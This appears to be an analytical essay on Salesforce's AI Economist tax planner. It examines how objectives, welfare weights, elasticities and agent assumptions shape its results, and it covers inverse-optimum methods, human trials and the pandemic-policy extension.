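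The label "utilitarian" matters even more in the one-round economy where the AI planner matched the Saez formula. Zheng and colleagues report that having no tax gave substantially lower "utilitarian" welfare there than either the Saez schedule or the AI one, which is possible only because the weights favour low earners. Utility in this economy is income after tax minus the cost of work, so an extra coin is worth the same to everybody. With equal weights, moving coins between agents would leave the total unchanged and any tax that discouraged work would lower it, so the best policy would be no tax at all.

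### The gains depend on how the rival was set up

The headline results compare the AI planner with the Saez formula, which sets tax rates from the distribution of incomes, a set of welfare weights and the elasticity of income, meaning how strongly reported income responds to tax. The size of the gain changed with the version, the number of agents and the objective:

| Version | Agents | Objective | Gain over Saez |
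|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | Equality × productivity | 16% |
| 2022 | 4 | Equality × productivity | 12% |
| 2022 | 4 | Utility weighted by inverse income | 8% |
| 2022 | 10 | Equality × productivity | 8.6% |
| 2022 | 10 | Utility weighted by inverse income | 2% |

The 2022 gains are for the Open-Quadrant map, where water divides the land into four connected areas, as it did in 2020.

The Saez baseline had two disadvantages in 2020. Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity by a regression on the 30,000 most recent incomes and tax rates in the simulation, a reasonable method that may not give the formula its best score. They also gave the formula welfare weights inverse to income but judged the result on equality times productivity, the measure the AI planner had been trained on. They acknowledged this mismatch and said that, in practice, the inverse weights tended to raise that product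 anyway.

In 2022 the team removed the first handicap. They tried a range of elasticities for each map and objective, and kept the one that gave the Saez schedule its highest score. In the four-agent economy the best elasticity was about 3, compared with a regression estimate of 0.87. The planner's gain in equality times productivity was smaller than in 2020, but the better baseline may not fully explain this, because the team also changed the agents' starting positions and trained for longer.

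The second handicap remained, because both versions of the paper gave the Saez formula weights inverse to income even when they compared policies on equality times productivity. For that comparison, the formula needs weights like the rank weights derived above, which measure how much one more coin for each agent adds to the product. For the final incomes under the no-tax policy in the example, the rank weights are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0, from poorest to richest. Weights inverse to income, scaled to the same total, are 2.38, 0.79, 0.59 and 0.24. They give the second-poorest person much less weight and the richest person some weight instead of none.

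With both four and ten agents, the planner's lead was larger on the product than on the objective that resembled the formula's own. We would expect this if part of the lead came from giving the two methods different objectives. The evidence is only suggestive, because percentage gains in different scores aren't directly comparable. The planner also had a real advantage, because the Saez formula assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't affect anyone else, but agents in this economy trade with each other.

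In 2020 the AI schedule raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no tax, so their product, which was the planner's objective, rose by about 31%. Someone who cared only about total income would have seen the same result as an 11% loss.

### The tax schedules and who comes out ahead

The US schedule is progressive, with rates rising from 10% to 37% as income increases. The Saez schedule was mostly regressive in this economy, with lower rates on higher incomes. The AI schedules were neither progressive nor regressive. In the four-agent economy of 2022, the planner set its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on income just below and just above that range (9 to 39 and 160 to 510). Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the rates in the original study were above 50% at all income levels and reached 80% for lower earners, which they call regressive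 and unlikely to be politically palatable.

High tax rates on low incomes do not necessarily make the poor worse off in this game, because the agents get all the revenue back in equal shares. Suppose the rate is 80% on the first 84.2 coins and zero on anything above, and two agents earn 20 and 100 coins. They pay about 16 and 67 coins in tax, and each gets about 42 back, so the poorer agent ends up with about 46 and the richer with 74. This schedule more than doubles the poorer agent's income, but it weakens that agent's incentive to earn more.

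The low-skilled agents did end up better off in the experiments. In the 2020 experiments, they had more coins after taxes and transfers under the AI schedule than under any of the baselines. In the 2022 experiments, transfers from the most skilled agent to the others were 46% larger than under the baselines, and the low-skilled agents also earned 9% more from trading.

Even a planner that puts no weight on the richest agent has a reason not to tax that agent too heavily, because the agents trade with each other. When the tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled agent bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of the two least skilled agents, who never earned enough to reach that bracket.

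The objective also changed which of the older schedules looked better. Zheng and colleagues found that the Saez schedule beat the US schedule on utility weighted by inverse income in every economy they tried. But the US schedule often beat Saez on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents, even though the team had tuned the elasticity in the Saez formula for that objective.

The AI planner had the highest average score throughout, as expected, since it was trained separately for each objective. In one ten-agent economy, however, its lead over the US tax schedule on equality times productivity was too small to rule out chance.

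The effect on the AI tax schedules was less regular. With four agents, the planner learned similar rates for both objectives. With ten, the schedules diverged, and overall rates were lower for equality times productivity. One likely reason is that this product counts the income lost when an agent works less, but not the leisure gained. The weighted sum of utilities counts both, so a tax that discourages work lowers that score less.

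The researchers' choice of map also affected the tax schedule. On some maps, water separated agents with access to both wood and stone from agents who had only stone. When the objective was equality times productivity, the planner taxed income between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than income below 84 if the two most skilled agents had access to both materials, and at higher rates if they had only stone. Zheng and colleagues found a median distance of 0.57 between the schedules learned in different settings, compared with 0.15 between repeated runs of the same setting. But their settings combined six economies with two objectives, so the figure does not show how much of the difference came from the objective alone.

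### "Free to choose any policy objective"

Zheng and colleagues stressed in 2022, as in 2020, that "the designer is free to choose any policy objective", including one that is hard to handle mathematically. A critic who dislikes their formulas and prefers to reward the poorest agent's income can substitute that objective and train again. The team also planned to release its code, and in 2022 it reported results for two objectives side by side, so readers can see that the Saez and US schedules swap ranks between them.

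This is a good answer to the charge that the method forces one set of values on its users. But it does not make any particular schedule neutral, because each one comes from a planner that somebody has given an objective. The Salesforce researchers chose both objectives in these experiments before training began, and both give more weight to people with less money. Many readers will agree with that choice, but someone else could use the same freedom to choose the opposite. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could use a future, larger version to increase inequality and "hide this action behind the results of an AI system".

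### What newer planners reward

Researchers have since built larger economies and faster algorithms, and several have kept some form of the original trade-off. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, trained a planner in the four-agent economy that also inferred the agents' hidden skills from their behaviour. Their general method defines social welfare as the sum of all agents' rewards, but in the tax experiment they measured it as equality times productivity. Effort lowers the agents' rewards in that economy but does not lower equality times productivity, so the best tax under one measure may not be the best under the other.

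*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) models several governments competing for capital, which tends to leave places with above-average capital taxes. Each government maximises the logarithm of its own output multiplied by one minus a Gini index that covers both income and wealth. No government's reward includes people outside its borders. Compared with a standard learning algorithm, the paper's new algorithm reduced the income Gini index by 5.0% and raised average output by 4.1%.

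Guo and colleagues say they took the logarithm to keep the numbers small and training stable, but it also changes how the formula weighs equality against output. Using the Gini index of the four incomes and treating total income as output, the three invented policies now score 3.17 for no tax, 3.93 for the moderate tax and 4.35 for the heavy tax. The heavy tax scores highest because the logarithm makes a large fall in output look small, so equality has more effect on the score. The result also depends on the unit of money. If incomes are measured in hundreds, the totals are 1.8, 1.7 and 1.2, the scores become 0.36, 0.41 and 0.17, and the moderate tax scores highest again. A change of currency could therefore change the recommended policy, which cannot happen when equality is multiplied by productivity without the logarithm.

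Some newer systems leave more of the choice to the user. *EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a platform with separate government agents for taxes, pensions and central banking. It lists the tax authority's reward as "GDP growth, equality, welfare" and the pension authority's as the sustainability of the pension fund. In one simulation, raising the retirement age from 60 to 70 kept the fund solvent for 15 more years and increased output, but lowered social welfare and utility per person. A planner given only the pension authority's reward would score higher for this change despite the loss of welfare.

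Counting households' work effort in a tax planner's reward can change the direction of policy. In *ADAGE* (2025), a framework for economic simulations in which the rules and the agents adapt to each other, the government sets income and asset taxes to maximise households' lifetime welfare. The learned taxes raised welfare well above the level without intervention by getting households to work less. Equality also improved, although it was not part of the objective. If the reward had been equality times productivity, the extra free time would have added nothing to the score, and any output lost as a result would have lowered it.

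## Work back from a tax schedule to the values it implies

Sometimes only the final tax rates are public, or the planner's reward is too complicated to read. Economists had this problem long before AI planners existed, because governments publish their tax schedules but not the objective functions behind them. They took a formula that calculates optimal tax rates from welfare weights and reversed it, so that they inferred the welfare weights from the tax rates.

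### The Saez formula and its inverse

The formula is the one behind the AI Economist's main baseline. It gives the best tax rate τ on the next dollar earned at a given income:

τ = (1 − *G*)/(1 − *G* + α*e*)

*G* is the average welfare weight on everyone who earns more than that income, scaled so that the population average is 1. If *G* is 0.6, a dollar given to these people counts as much as 60 cents spread evenly over everyone.

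The term α describes how thick the top of the income distribution is. Formally, it is the income level times the density of people at that level, divided by the share of people above it. Where top incomes follow a Pareto distribution, as they roughly do in many countries, α determines how much people above any given income earn on average relative to that income. They earn three times as much if α is 1.5, and one and a half times as much if α is 3. A low α therefore means a thick top, with a lot of income to tax.

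The last term, *e*, is the elasticity, the percentage change in reported income when the share kept after tax changes by one percent.

Solving the formula for *G* gives the inverse:

*G* = 1 − α*e*τ/(1 − τ)

A thought experiment from *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences* (Bourguignon and Spadaro, 2008) shows where this comes from. Suppose the tax rate on income just above $100,000 is 50%, 1,000 people earn more than $100,000, and α is 1.5, so about 15 of the 1,000 earn between $100,000 and $101,000. The government raises the rate in this band to 51%. Nearly all of the 1,000 pay $10 more, about $10,000 in total. The 15 people in the band keep 49 cents of their next dollar instead of 50, which is 2% less. If the elasticity is 0.25, each earns 0.5% less, or about $500, and the government loses half of that in tax. The table shows the result for three elasticities.

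| Elasticity | Extra tax from people above | Tax lost in the band | Net revenue | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $10,000 | $3,750 | $6,250 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | $7,500 | $2,500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $15,000 | −$5,000 | −0.5 |

If 50% is the optimal rate, this small change must leave social welfare unchanged. In the first row, $10,000 held by high earners must therefore be worth as much to social welfare as $6,250 spread over the population, so *G* is 0.625. The calculation leaves out any harm to the 15 people from working less, because they were nearly indifferent between their last hour of work and an hour of free time.

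In the last row, raising the rate loses money. Cutting it would leave high earners better off and bring in more tax to share among everyone. A designer who understood this and still kept the 50% rate would have to regard a gain to high earners as bad in itself, which is what a negative weight means. Economists call such an objective non-Paretian because it violates the Pareto principle, which holds that a change is good if it benefits somebody and harms nobody. A kinder explanation is that the designer underestimates how much people respond to tax.

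The same rate can therefore reflect different values under different factual assumptions. Two designers might both choose 50%, one because they believe the elasticity is 0.25 and give high earners more than half the average weight, the other because they believe it is 0.5 and give high earners a quarter of the average weight. Nobody could distinguish the two designers by looking at the schedule alone. Bourguignon and Spadaro prove that, under mild conditions, any schedule is consistent with non-negative weights if the designer believes the elasticity is low enough.

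Published estimates vary enough to allow such disagreements. *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (Lockwood and Weinzierl, 2016) quotes a survey that puts the best estimates between 0.12 and 0.40. For a 50% rate and α = 1.5, that range implies a *G* from 0.82 down to 0.40.

*G* is the average weight on everyone above a given income, so finding the weight on a narrower group takes one more step. If *G* is 0.6 for the top 10% and 0.4 for the top 1%, the 9% in between have an average weight of (10 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4)/9, or about 0.62. Bourguignon and Spadaro warn that weights at individual income levels are less reliable than the averages, because they depend on how quickly the tax rate and the number of people change from one income to the next.

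### What the method found in real tax systems

Economists call this the inverse-optimum method. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) cites a 1977 paper by Christiansen as an early example. In 1984 Ahmad and Stern applied the method to India's indirect taxes and found negative weights on some people.

Bourguignon and Spadaro applied this method to French income taxes and benefits, using single workers from a 1995 household survey. They assumed elasticities of 0.1 and 0.5, and under both the weights were positive and fell as income rose. They then added health insurance contributions, which French workers paid roughly in proportion to their earnings although the cover was similar for everyone. With these included and an elasticity of 0.5, the average weight on people above about the 92nd percentile of wages turned negative. The highest elasticity that kept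 every weight positive fell from about 0.75 to about 0.35. The value that the French system appeared to place on high earners' income therefore depended partly on what the researchers counted as a tax.

In the United States, Lockwood and Weinzierl found the opposite pattern. Assuming an elasticity of 0.3, they calculated that the top 1% of earners had a weight above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010. Tax researchers usually assume a weight much closer to zero. For example, if utility is the logarithm of consumption, a dollar for the average top-1% household in 2007 counts 3.9% as much as a dollar for the median family. When Lockwood and Weinzierl assumed an elasticity of 0.6, the top weight in 2010 was still above 0.4.

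Lockwood and Weinzierl conclude that at least one of three common assumptions must be wrong: that tax policy broadly reflects the public's values, that the elasticity is in the usual range, or that the public gives top earners very little weight. They found no evidence that officials believed in an unusually high elasticity. A large majority of Americans told pollsters that high earners should pay more, which suggests that policy did not reflect their values. However, a new survey by the two economists indicated that such answers may depend on the information people get beforehand. If a congressional committee or a self-interested group of voters decides the tax rates, the weights describe that group's judgments, but the inversion cannot identify the group.

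*Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* (2014) applied the method to 17 EU countries and the US. According to Lockwood and Weinzierl, related work on 2005 data found that weights varied less with income in the US than in many European countries. They also report that a Dutch study of political parties' tax proposals found negative weights on top earners unless the elasticity was small.

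Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, interprets the same numbers without assuming that anyone optimised the tax schedule. Using all US income tax returns for 2012, Hendren estimated weights that fell from about 1.15 for the lowest earners to about 0.65 for the highest. Each weight is also the cost to the government of giving a dollar to people at that income through the tax system, about $1.15 for low earners and $0.65 for high earners. These costs differ from a dollar because people change how much they earn in response. By making taxes less progressive, the government could take a dollar from the poor and give about $1.77 to the rich.

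In the worked example, the government would have to give up $6,250 to return $10,000 to the high earners. This follows from taxes and behaviour, and would be true even if someone had chosen the 50% rate at random. It is evidence of values only if someone knew about this trade-off and chose to accept it.

### Ideas of fairness that a sum of utilities leaves out

Even a correct inversion shows only how much weight each income group gets. Two designers may give a group the same weight for different reasons, some of which have little to do with how much people enjoy an extra dollar. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, therefore propose starting from the weights themselves. Society decides how much an extra dollar for each person is worth, and a small budget-neutral tax reform is desirable if the weighted gains exceed the weighted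 losses. The Saez formula keeps its form, with the new weights inside *G*.

Generalised weights can depend on facts that ordinary utility functions ignore. Libertarian weights, for example, rise with the tax a person already pays. If everyone's earnings are fixed, so that taxes discourage nobody, maximising the sum of identical utilities in which extra money matters less to richer people leads to a 100% tax and equal incomes, while purely libertarian weights lead to no tax at all. In a survey by Saez and Stantcheva, people's answers fell between the two. Other weights favour people from disadvantaged families, or rule out taxes based on height, which a utilitarian might support because taller people tend to earn more.

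Weights can also depend on what people would have done under other rules. Saez and Stantcheva consider a flat tax on workers that pays for equal transfers to everyone. The best rate is (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *e*), where *g* is the average welfare weight with each person counted in proportion to their income, again relative to the population average. Suppose 80 people in 100 work and earn the same wage, the elasticity *e* is 0.25, and the designer gives workers a weight of 1 and non-workers a weight of 2. The best rate is then 40%. If the designer believes that 5 of the 20 non-workers would take a job if there were no taxes or transfers, and gives those five a weight of zero, the best rate falls to about 27% with the same elasticity and employment.

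The designer gave full support to fifteen non-workers and none to the other five. Someone inverting the 27% rate would find an average weight of 1.5 on non-workers, and could easily conclude that the designer cared only moderately about them all. Saez and Stantcheva show that some weighted sum of utilities fits any best tax of this kind after the fact, but the designer would have to know the best tax before they could write down that sum.

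Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, argues that this freedom leads to inconsistency. Unless the weights have an essentially utilitarian structure, they can rank a first tax policy above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Sher argues that this matters even if Saez and Stantcheva claim only to judge small reforms to an existing system, as a defender might reply. If the existing system fails the test, someone has to look for a better one, and will then need to compare many policies.

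The objection matters for AI planners because they are trained to maximise a number, and no number can represent a cyclical ranking. A designer who cares about taxpayers' rights as well as welfare could put both into one objective. Sher sketches this approach and accepts that it may sometimes choose a policy that leaves everybody worse off in order to protect those rights.

### Why the AI Economist had two elasticities

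The AI Economist's agents trade with each other, which the Saez formula does not account for. This helps explain why the regression gave an elasticity of 0.87 while trial and error gave about 3. For the regression, Zheng and colleagues trained agents under a range of flat taxes and measured how total income changed with the share of income that agents kept.

The higher elasticity worked best in the formula for both objectives, and the choice of elasticity has a large effect on tax rates. If α is 1.5 and *G* is not negative, the formula gives a rate of at most 43% with an elasticity of 0.87 and at most 18% with an elasticity of 3.

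The elasticity of 3 is better understood as a correction than as a measurement of how strongly agents respond. When a higher tax leads the skilled builder to buy less, the gatherers lose income. The formula leaves out this loss, although both objectives give the gatherers' coins a high weight. The regression includes the lost sales in total income but weights every coin equally. Entering a higher elasticity partly makes up for the omission by lowering the tax rates.

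Zheng and colleagues call interactions between agents "a key factor" in the mismatch. This explanation fits their one-round economy, where nobody traded and the formula matched the AI planner. But in their main text they report no run of the larger game with trade switched off. Agents' shifting of income between tax years and the use of a single elasticity for all incomes may also have contributed.

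Ignoring trade can also mislead anyone who runs the formula backwards. Take the 50% rate again, with an elasticity of 0.25, and suppose that the people who cut their earnings also buy less from low earners, who lose $1,000 after tax. If the low earners have a weight of 1.5, raising the rate has an extra social cost of $1,500. The rate is now optimal only if $10,000 × *G* + $1,500 = $6,250, so *G* is 0.475. An analyst who left out trade would calculate 0.625 and overestimate the designer's concern for high earners, because part of the reason for not taxing them more was to protect the people who sell to them.

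### Can the method be used on an AI-designed schedule?

No well-known study works back from an AI-designed tax schedule to the values it implies. The studies above start from taxes that governments enacted or parties proposed. Zheng and colleagues use the Saez formula forwards, to produce a schedule for comparison, and so does *LLM Economist* (2025), which has a language model set the tax rates.

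Inverting an AI schedule would require some care, because training may stop short of the best rates. In one *LLM Economist* experiment, a grid search found rates that produced 10% more social welfare than the planner's. An inversion would assume the planner's rates were optimal and so convert its mistakes into welfare weights.

Limits on the policy space cause similar errors. The formula assumes the designer can choose a separate rate at every income, but the AI Economist sets one rate for each of seven brackets. Suppose the rate is 50% throughout a bracket, the elasticity is 0.25, and α rises from 1 at the bottom to 2 at the top. The inverse formula gives a *G* of 0.75 at the bottom and 0.5 at the top, a difference the planner could not choose. A planner that wanted to subsidise low wages, but could not set a rate below zero, would choose zero, and the formula would give a *G* of 1 however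 large a subsidy the planner wanted. Similarly, a designer who would rather tax wealth may set high income taxes because the program includes no other tax.

A newer difficulty arises when taxpayers let AI agents make economic choices for them. The formula can ignore the harm from small changes in work because it assumes that people choose for themselves and choose well. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) shows that this reasoning fails if an AI agent follows a rule the government cannot see. Two populations can then have the same income statistics and the same response to a tax, while the same reform affects their welfare differently. In 4,500 test runs with five AI models, the models departed from good choices at different points and in different directions, so a correction that suited one might not suit another.

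Anyone with access to the simulation can avoid many of these problems by measuring the effects directly. They would raise the rate in each bracket slightly, let the agents adapt, and record how many coins each agent gains or loses, including through trade. If the schedule is optimal for an objective based on coins, the gains and losses, multiplied by the right weights, add up to zero for every bracket whose rate isn't already at its limit. Seven brackets therefore give up to seven equations. With four agents, only three relative weights are unknown, because the fourth sets the scale, so the extra equations can be used to check whether any set of weights fits the schedule. For a planner trained on equality times productivity, the weights should come out close to 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. With ten agents, seven equations are too few to determine the nine unknown weights.

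## Check the people inside the simulation

To infer welfare weights from a tax schedule, an analyst has to know how strongly the designer expected people to respond to tax. When an AI planner sets the rates, its makers build that expectation into the simulated agents. A high tax raises a lot of money with little loss of output if the agents barely respond, but if they respond strongly, the same tax shrinks the economy and redistribution looks less worthwhile.

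Designers with different values can therefore choose the same tax rate, as in the earlier 50% example. In the flat-tax formula, (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *e*), a higher elasticity *e* means that people respond more strongly to tax, and a lower welfare weight *g* means that the designer wants to redistribute more. A change in assumed behaviour can have the same effect on the rate as a change in values.

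| | Weak response (*e* = 0.2) | Strong response (*e* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Keen to redistribute (*g* = 0.6) | 67% | 50% |
| Less keen (*g* = 0.8) | 50% | 33% |

The rate depends only on the elasticity *e* divided by 1 − *g*, so doubling *e* lowers the rate as much as halving 1 − *g*. Tacchetti and colleagues note that optimal rates in Saez's work range from about 20% to about 80%, depending on the elasticity assumed.

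### What the AI Economist assumed about people

In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, the agents' response to tax came from the utility formula, the cost of labour and the rules of the game, rather than from an elasticity set directly. We can see the formula's effect in an agent whose income is proportional to its labour, who pays a flat tax τ and has no other income. The labour that maximises its utility is proportional to (1 − τ) raised to the power (1 − η)/η, so its elasticity is (1 − η)/η.

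In the 2020 version η was 0.23, which gives this simplified agent an elasticity of about 3.3, so a 20% tax would cut its income by more than half. If η were 0.8, the elasticity would be 0.25 and the same tax would cut income by about 5%. Time limits, trade and transfers change the response in the full game, where the 2022 regression estimated an elasticity of 0.87. That is still more than twice the top of the 0.12 to 0.40 range that Lockwood and Weinzierl quote for real taxpayers.

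The same η also enters the planner's objective when that objective is a weighted sum of utilities. Raising η makes agents respond less to tax and makes a coin worth more to a poor agent relative to a rich one. Whoever sets η is therefore making both a factual claim about work and a judgment about the value of money.

The researchers made several other assumptions about the agents:

| Assumption | What it leaves out |
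|---|---|
| Each agent maximises its own utility, from coins and effort | Concern for fairness, generosity, spite, habit |
| All agents share one utility formula | People who value money or free time differently |
| Each type of action costs every agent the same effort | Illness, disability, age, care duties |
| Skills come from a Pareto distribution with a cap, and stay fixed | Training, career breaks, different pay for the same skill |
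| All agents use one trained network | Unequal knowledge of the tax rules |
| Nobody can leave | Emigration, moving money abroad |

Treating labour as equally burdensome for everyone can make a hardship look like a benefit. Suppose a parent's earnings fall by half because a sick child needs care for half the day. The game has no action for care, so those hours would count as free time in the utility formula. The inverse-income weights would partly compensate by giving the parent's utility more weight, but equality times productivity would reflect only the lost coins.

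Because the agents share a network, when one discovers a way to avoid tax, such as moving income between tax years, the others can use it too. In real economies, people with high incomes are more likely to have an accountant who knows such methods.

Later researchers have added some of the missing responses. Guo and colleagues built a tax game in which capital can move to places with lower taxes. In one experiment, households cut their saving early on but hardly changed their working hours. The AI Economist's agents don't decide separately how much to save and can't move their coins elsewhere, so its planner isn't penalized for tax rates that would drive savings abroad.

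### The case for rational agents

Zheng and colleagues defend rational agents as a useful benchmark. They also argue that rationality is a good assumption when the stakes are high and people face the same problem repeatedly, as they do with taxation. Their method addresses the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's objection that behaviour recorded under an old policy is a poor guide to behaviour under a new one, because people adjust. Agents that learn to maximise their utility can adjust to any tax schedule the planner tries.

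This argument is strong for business owners who can choose when to take their income, but weaker for employees whose contracts fix their hours. The researchers also had to choose the agents' goal, because rationality concerns only how well an agent pursues its goal. A perfectly rational agent could value fairness or time with its family.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in their 2022 paper. They warn that unrepresentative simulations could lead to biased policy recommendations "out of ignorance or malice", for instance if the training data under-represent some communities or parts of the workforce. They also say that rational behaviour is less relevant outside tax policy, in settings where psychological factors matter more.

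### People play the tax game

In 2020 Zheng and colleagues tested one of their tax schedules on US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do short online tasks for pay. In each session, participants played four five-minute games in groups of four. One game had no tax, and the others used the US, Saez and AI schedules, with the order randomized. Each participant received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the games. The average payment was $11.26 for about half an hour.

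The researchers had to change the game for human players. They switched off trade because none of the trading interfaces they tried was usable enough. Moving and gathering no longer took any effort, while building a house cost 50% more. People earned less than the trained agents, so the team divided the income brackets by three to make sure all of them came into use. The screen also showed players how many more houses they could profitably build, which may have brought their behaviour closer to that of the rational agents.

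The AI schedule was called "Camelback" after its shape, with high rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins before the rescaling. The team chose it from several trained models that had matched or beaten the baselines in simulation. Camelback had roughly matched the Saez schedule in simulation, so the experiment could not show whether the AI planner's 16% lead would persist with people.

| | First batch | Second batch |
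|---|---|---|
| Groups | Whoever was available for each game | The same four people throughout |
| Games played | 57 | 68 |
| Games kept | 51 | 60 |
| Participants | 58 | 57, of whom 51 appear in the results |
| Measure reported | Equality × productivity | Utility weighted by inverse income |
| Result for Camelback | Similar to Saez, significantly better than no tax | Significantly better than all three baselines |

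Zheng and colleagues report a different measure for each batch, so readers cannot check whether either result held in the other batch. They also excluded every game with a total income below 1,000 coins, because some players had lost their connection or stopped moving. This rule is another weakness. A tax that discourages building also lowers total income, so the rule could have removed games in which a tax did particular harm. They do not report how many of the 14 excluded games fell under each tax system.

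Switching off trade also removed one of the AI planner's main advantages over the Saez formula, which does not include trade, so a tie with Saez on equality times productivity is not very surprising. Camelback's better result on weighted utility is more impressive, since the 2020 planner had been trained on equality times productivity.

Human players also blocked one another's access to wood and stone, and sometimes trapped other players in corners, which the agents had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of trade, because an agent that can buy materials from others gains little by shutting them out. Both the players and the rules had changed, so the experiment cannot show how much of the blocking came from each. Training new agents without trade to see whether they also blocked each other would have helped separate the two.

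Tacchetti and colleagues call the human results "somewhat equivocal" and mention that they appeared only in an earlier version of the AI Economist paper. Parkes worked on both the review and the AI Economist, so this judgment is unlikely to reflect hostility to the project. The experiment shows that people could play under an AI-designed tax without the results collapsing, but it provides little evidence that the agents behaved like people.

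### From taxes to pandemic policy

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa et al., 2021) applies the AI Economist to COVID-19. The agents in this simulation are the governments of the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., and each decides how strict its restrictions are. The planner is the federal government, which sets direct payments of up to $55 per person per day. Residents appear only as totals, such as the number infected or unemployed.

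Each government maximises

*F* = α*H* + (1 − α)*E*

where *H* is a health index based on deaths, *E* is an economic index based on output, and α is the weight on health. The researchers scaled the indices so that the loosest possible restrictions give *H* = 0 and *E* = 1, and the strictest give *H* = 1 and *E* = 0.

They inferred α from what each government had actually done in 2020. They ran the real restrictions through the simulation to get *H* and *E*, and assumed that the government had achieved the best economic result available for that level of health. They described the available combinations by a curve, *E* = (1 − *H*)^*x*, and chose *x* so that it passed through the government's own result. They then looked for the α that would make this result the best point on the curve. Setting the derivative of *F* to zero gives

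α/(1 − α) = *xE*/(1 − *H*)

Suppose one state ends up with *H* = 0.6 and *E* = 0.6, and another with *H* = 0.3 and *E* = 0.9. The method gives the first a health weight of about 0.46 and the second about 0.28. If officials in the second state kept restrictions light because they underestimated the virus, the lower weight would still imply that they cared less about health. The AI would then be trained to pursue an objective based on their mistake.

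The results also conflict with the assumption behind the weights, which is that the real policies were optimal. With the inferred weights, the AI policies raised federal welfare by 4.7% over the real policies in the simulation. If the simulation is right, the real policies were not the best available, and the weights may not reflect what the governments wanted. Trott and colleagues say they inferred the weights to make the comparison easier, and that future users should specify their priorities first, with input from representative stakeholders.

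Spending depended heavily on the choice of weight. The real policies included $630 billion in direct payments, while the AI planner with the inferred weights paid out $35 billion on average. Quadrupling the ratio of health to economic weight for the federal government alone raised the planner's payments to $4.4 trillion, more than a hundred times as much.

Trott and colleagues list several limits on how they modelled people. Their simulation assumes that restrictions affect everyone in the same way and don't become less effective as people tire of them. The training also used data from all of 2020, which nobody had when the pandemic began. On data from early 2021, the simulation explained 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths.

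Salesforce commissioned an ethics assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. According to Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, the consultants warned that a simulation gives AI policies "a veneer of precision and objectivity". They also pointed out officials could adjust the parameters until they got the result they wanted. Without data broken down by race, gender or age, the simulation could not show which groups a policy would hurt.

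### Three ways to model a person

Designers can give simulated agents a goal, train them to copy recorded behaviour, or use the records to estimate what people want. Each method can fail when the planner proposes a rule that nobody has lived under.

| Method | What the designers supply | How it can fail under a new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rational agents | A goal | Real people have other goals or use rules of thumb |
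| Imitation | Records of choices under old rules | The copies carry on as before when people would change |
| Estimated utility | The same records, and the assumption that people acted in their own interest | Several goals fit the records but predict different responses |

Suppose records show that an employee worked 40 hours a week when the tax rate was 20% and again when it was 30%, and a planner is considering 60%. The employer may offer only 40-hour jobs, in which case the employee might quit altogether at 60%. An agent trained to imitate the records may well keep working 40 hours, because its training data contains no other examples. Someone estimating the employee's utility from the same records might conclude that the employee cares little about tax. A rational agent with the AI Economist's utility formula would gradually reduce its hours, which the employee could not do in such a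 job.

Tacchetti and colleagues add that imitation misses changes that depend on what other people do. Few people bought telephones until enough others had one, and then adoption jumped. Earlier records would not have revealed that jump. Estimated utility has a related weakness, because people seldom show what they would do in situations they normally avoid.

One remedy is to collect new data each time the rule changes. Researchers start with a random rule, record how people behave, train simulated copies of them, use the copies to design a better rule, and try it on new people. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a project that repeated this about seven times for an investment game, until its rule was more popular than strong human-designed ones. With each round, the copies learned from behaviour under rules more like the final one. This works for a short game, but a government could not try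 seven tax systems, each on a new population.

### Simulations fitted to real households

Some newer simulations replace the house-building game with households based on real data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a successor to the AI Economist, calibrated to US data, in which households face random changes in earnings and decide how much to work, spend and save. The survey calls this successor "a scale-up rather than a methodological alternative". Its households have more realistic finances than the house-builders, but researchers still have to choose the households' goals.

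*S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained decision models on household survey data. The smallest model predicted people's answers to new financial questions correctly 74.6% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have been right 71.8% of the time, so knowing about the household added less than three percentage points.

In a separate test on 1,060 households, a larger model predicted annual consumption with an average error only 3.4% smaller than a fully rational model's. The larger model also underestimated consumption by 19.7% on average, so a planner who relied on it would underestimate the revenue from a flat consumption tax by about a fifth. On this evidence, replacing rational agents with ones trained on survey data improves accuracy only slightly.

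### How to test whether the design depends on the agents

A reviewer with access to the simulation can measure how much a design depends on its assumptions about people. For the pandemic model, Salesforce gave out the code only to people who stated their name, affiliation and intended use. The test has six steps:

1. List the behavioural settings, such as η, labour costs, skills and the option to leave. Choose a plausible range for each before looking at any results.
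2. Change one setting and retrain the agents under the finished tax schedule, keeping the objective and the baselines the same. This shows whether the schedule still beats its rivals.
3. Retrain the planner as well, to see whether it now chooses different rates.
4. Repeat both steps with several random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events in a simulation.
5. Add agents of a different kind, for example some with care duties or some trained on recorded behaviour.
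6. Report the gains and losses of each group as well as the total.

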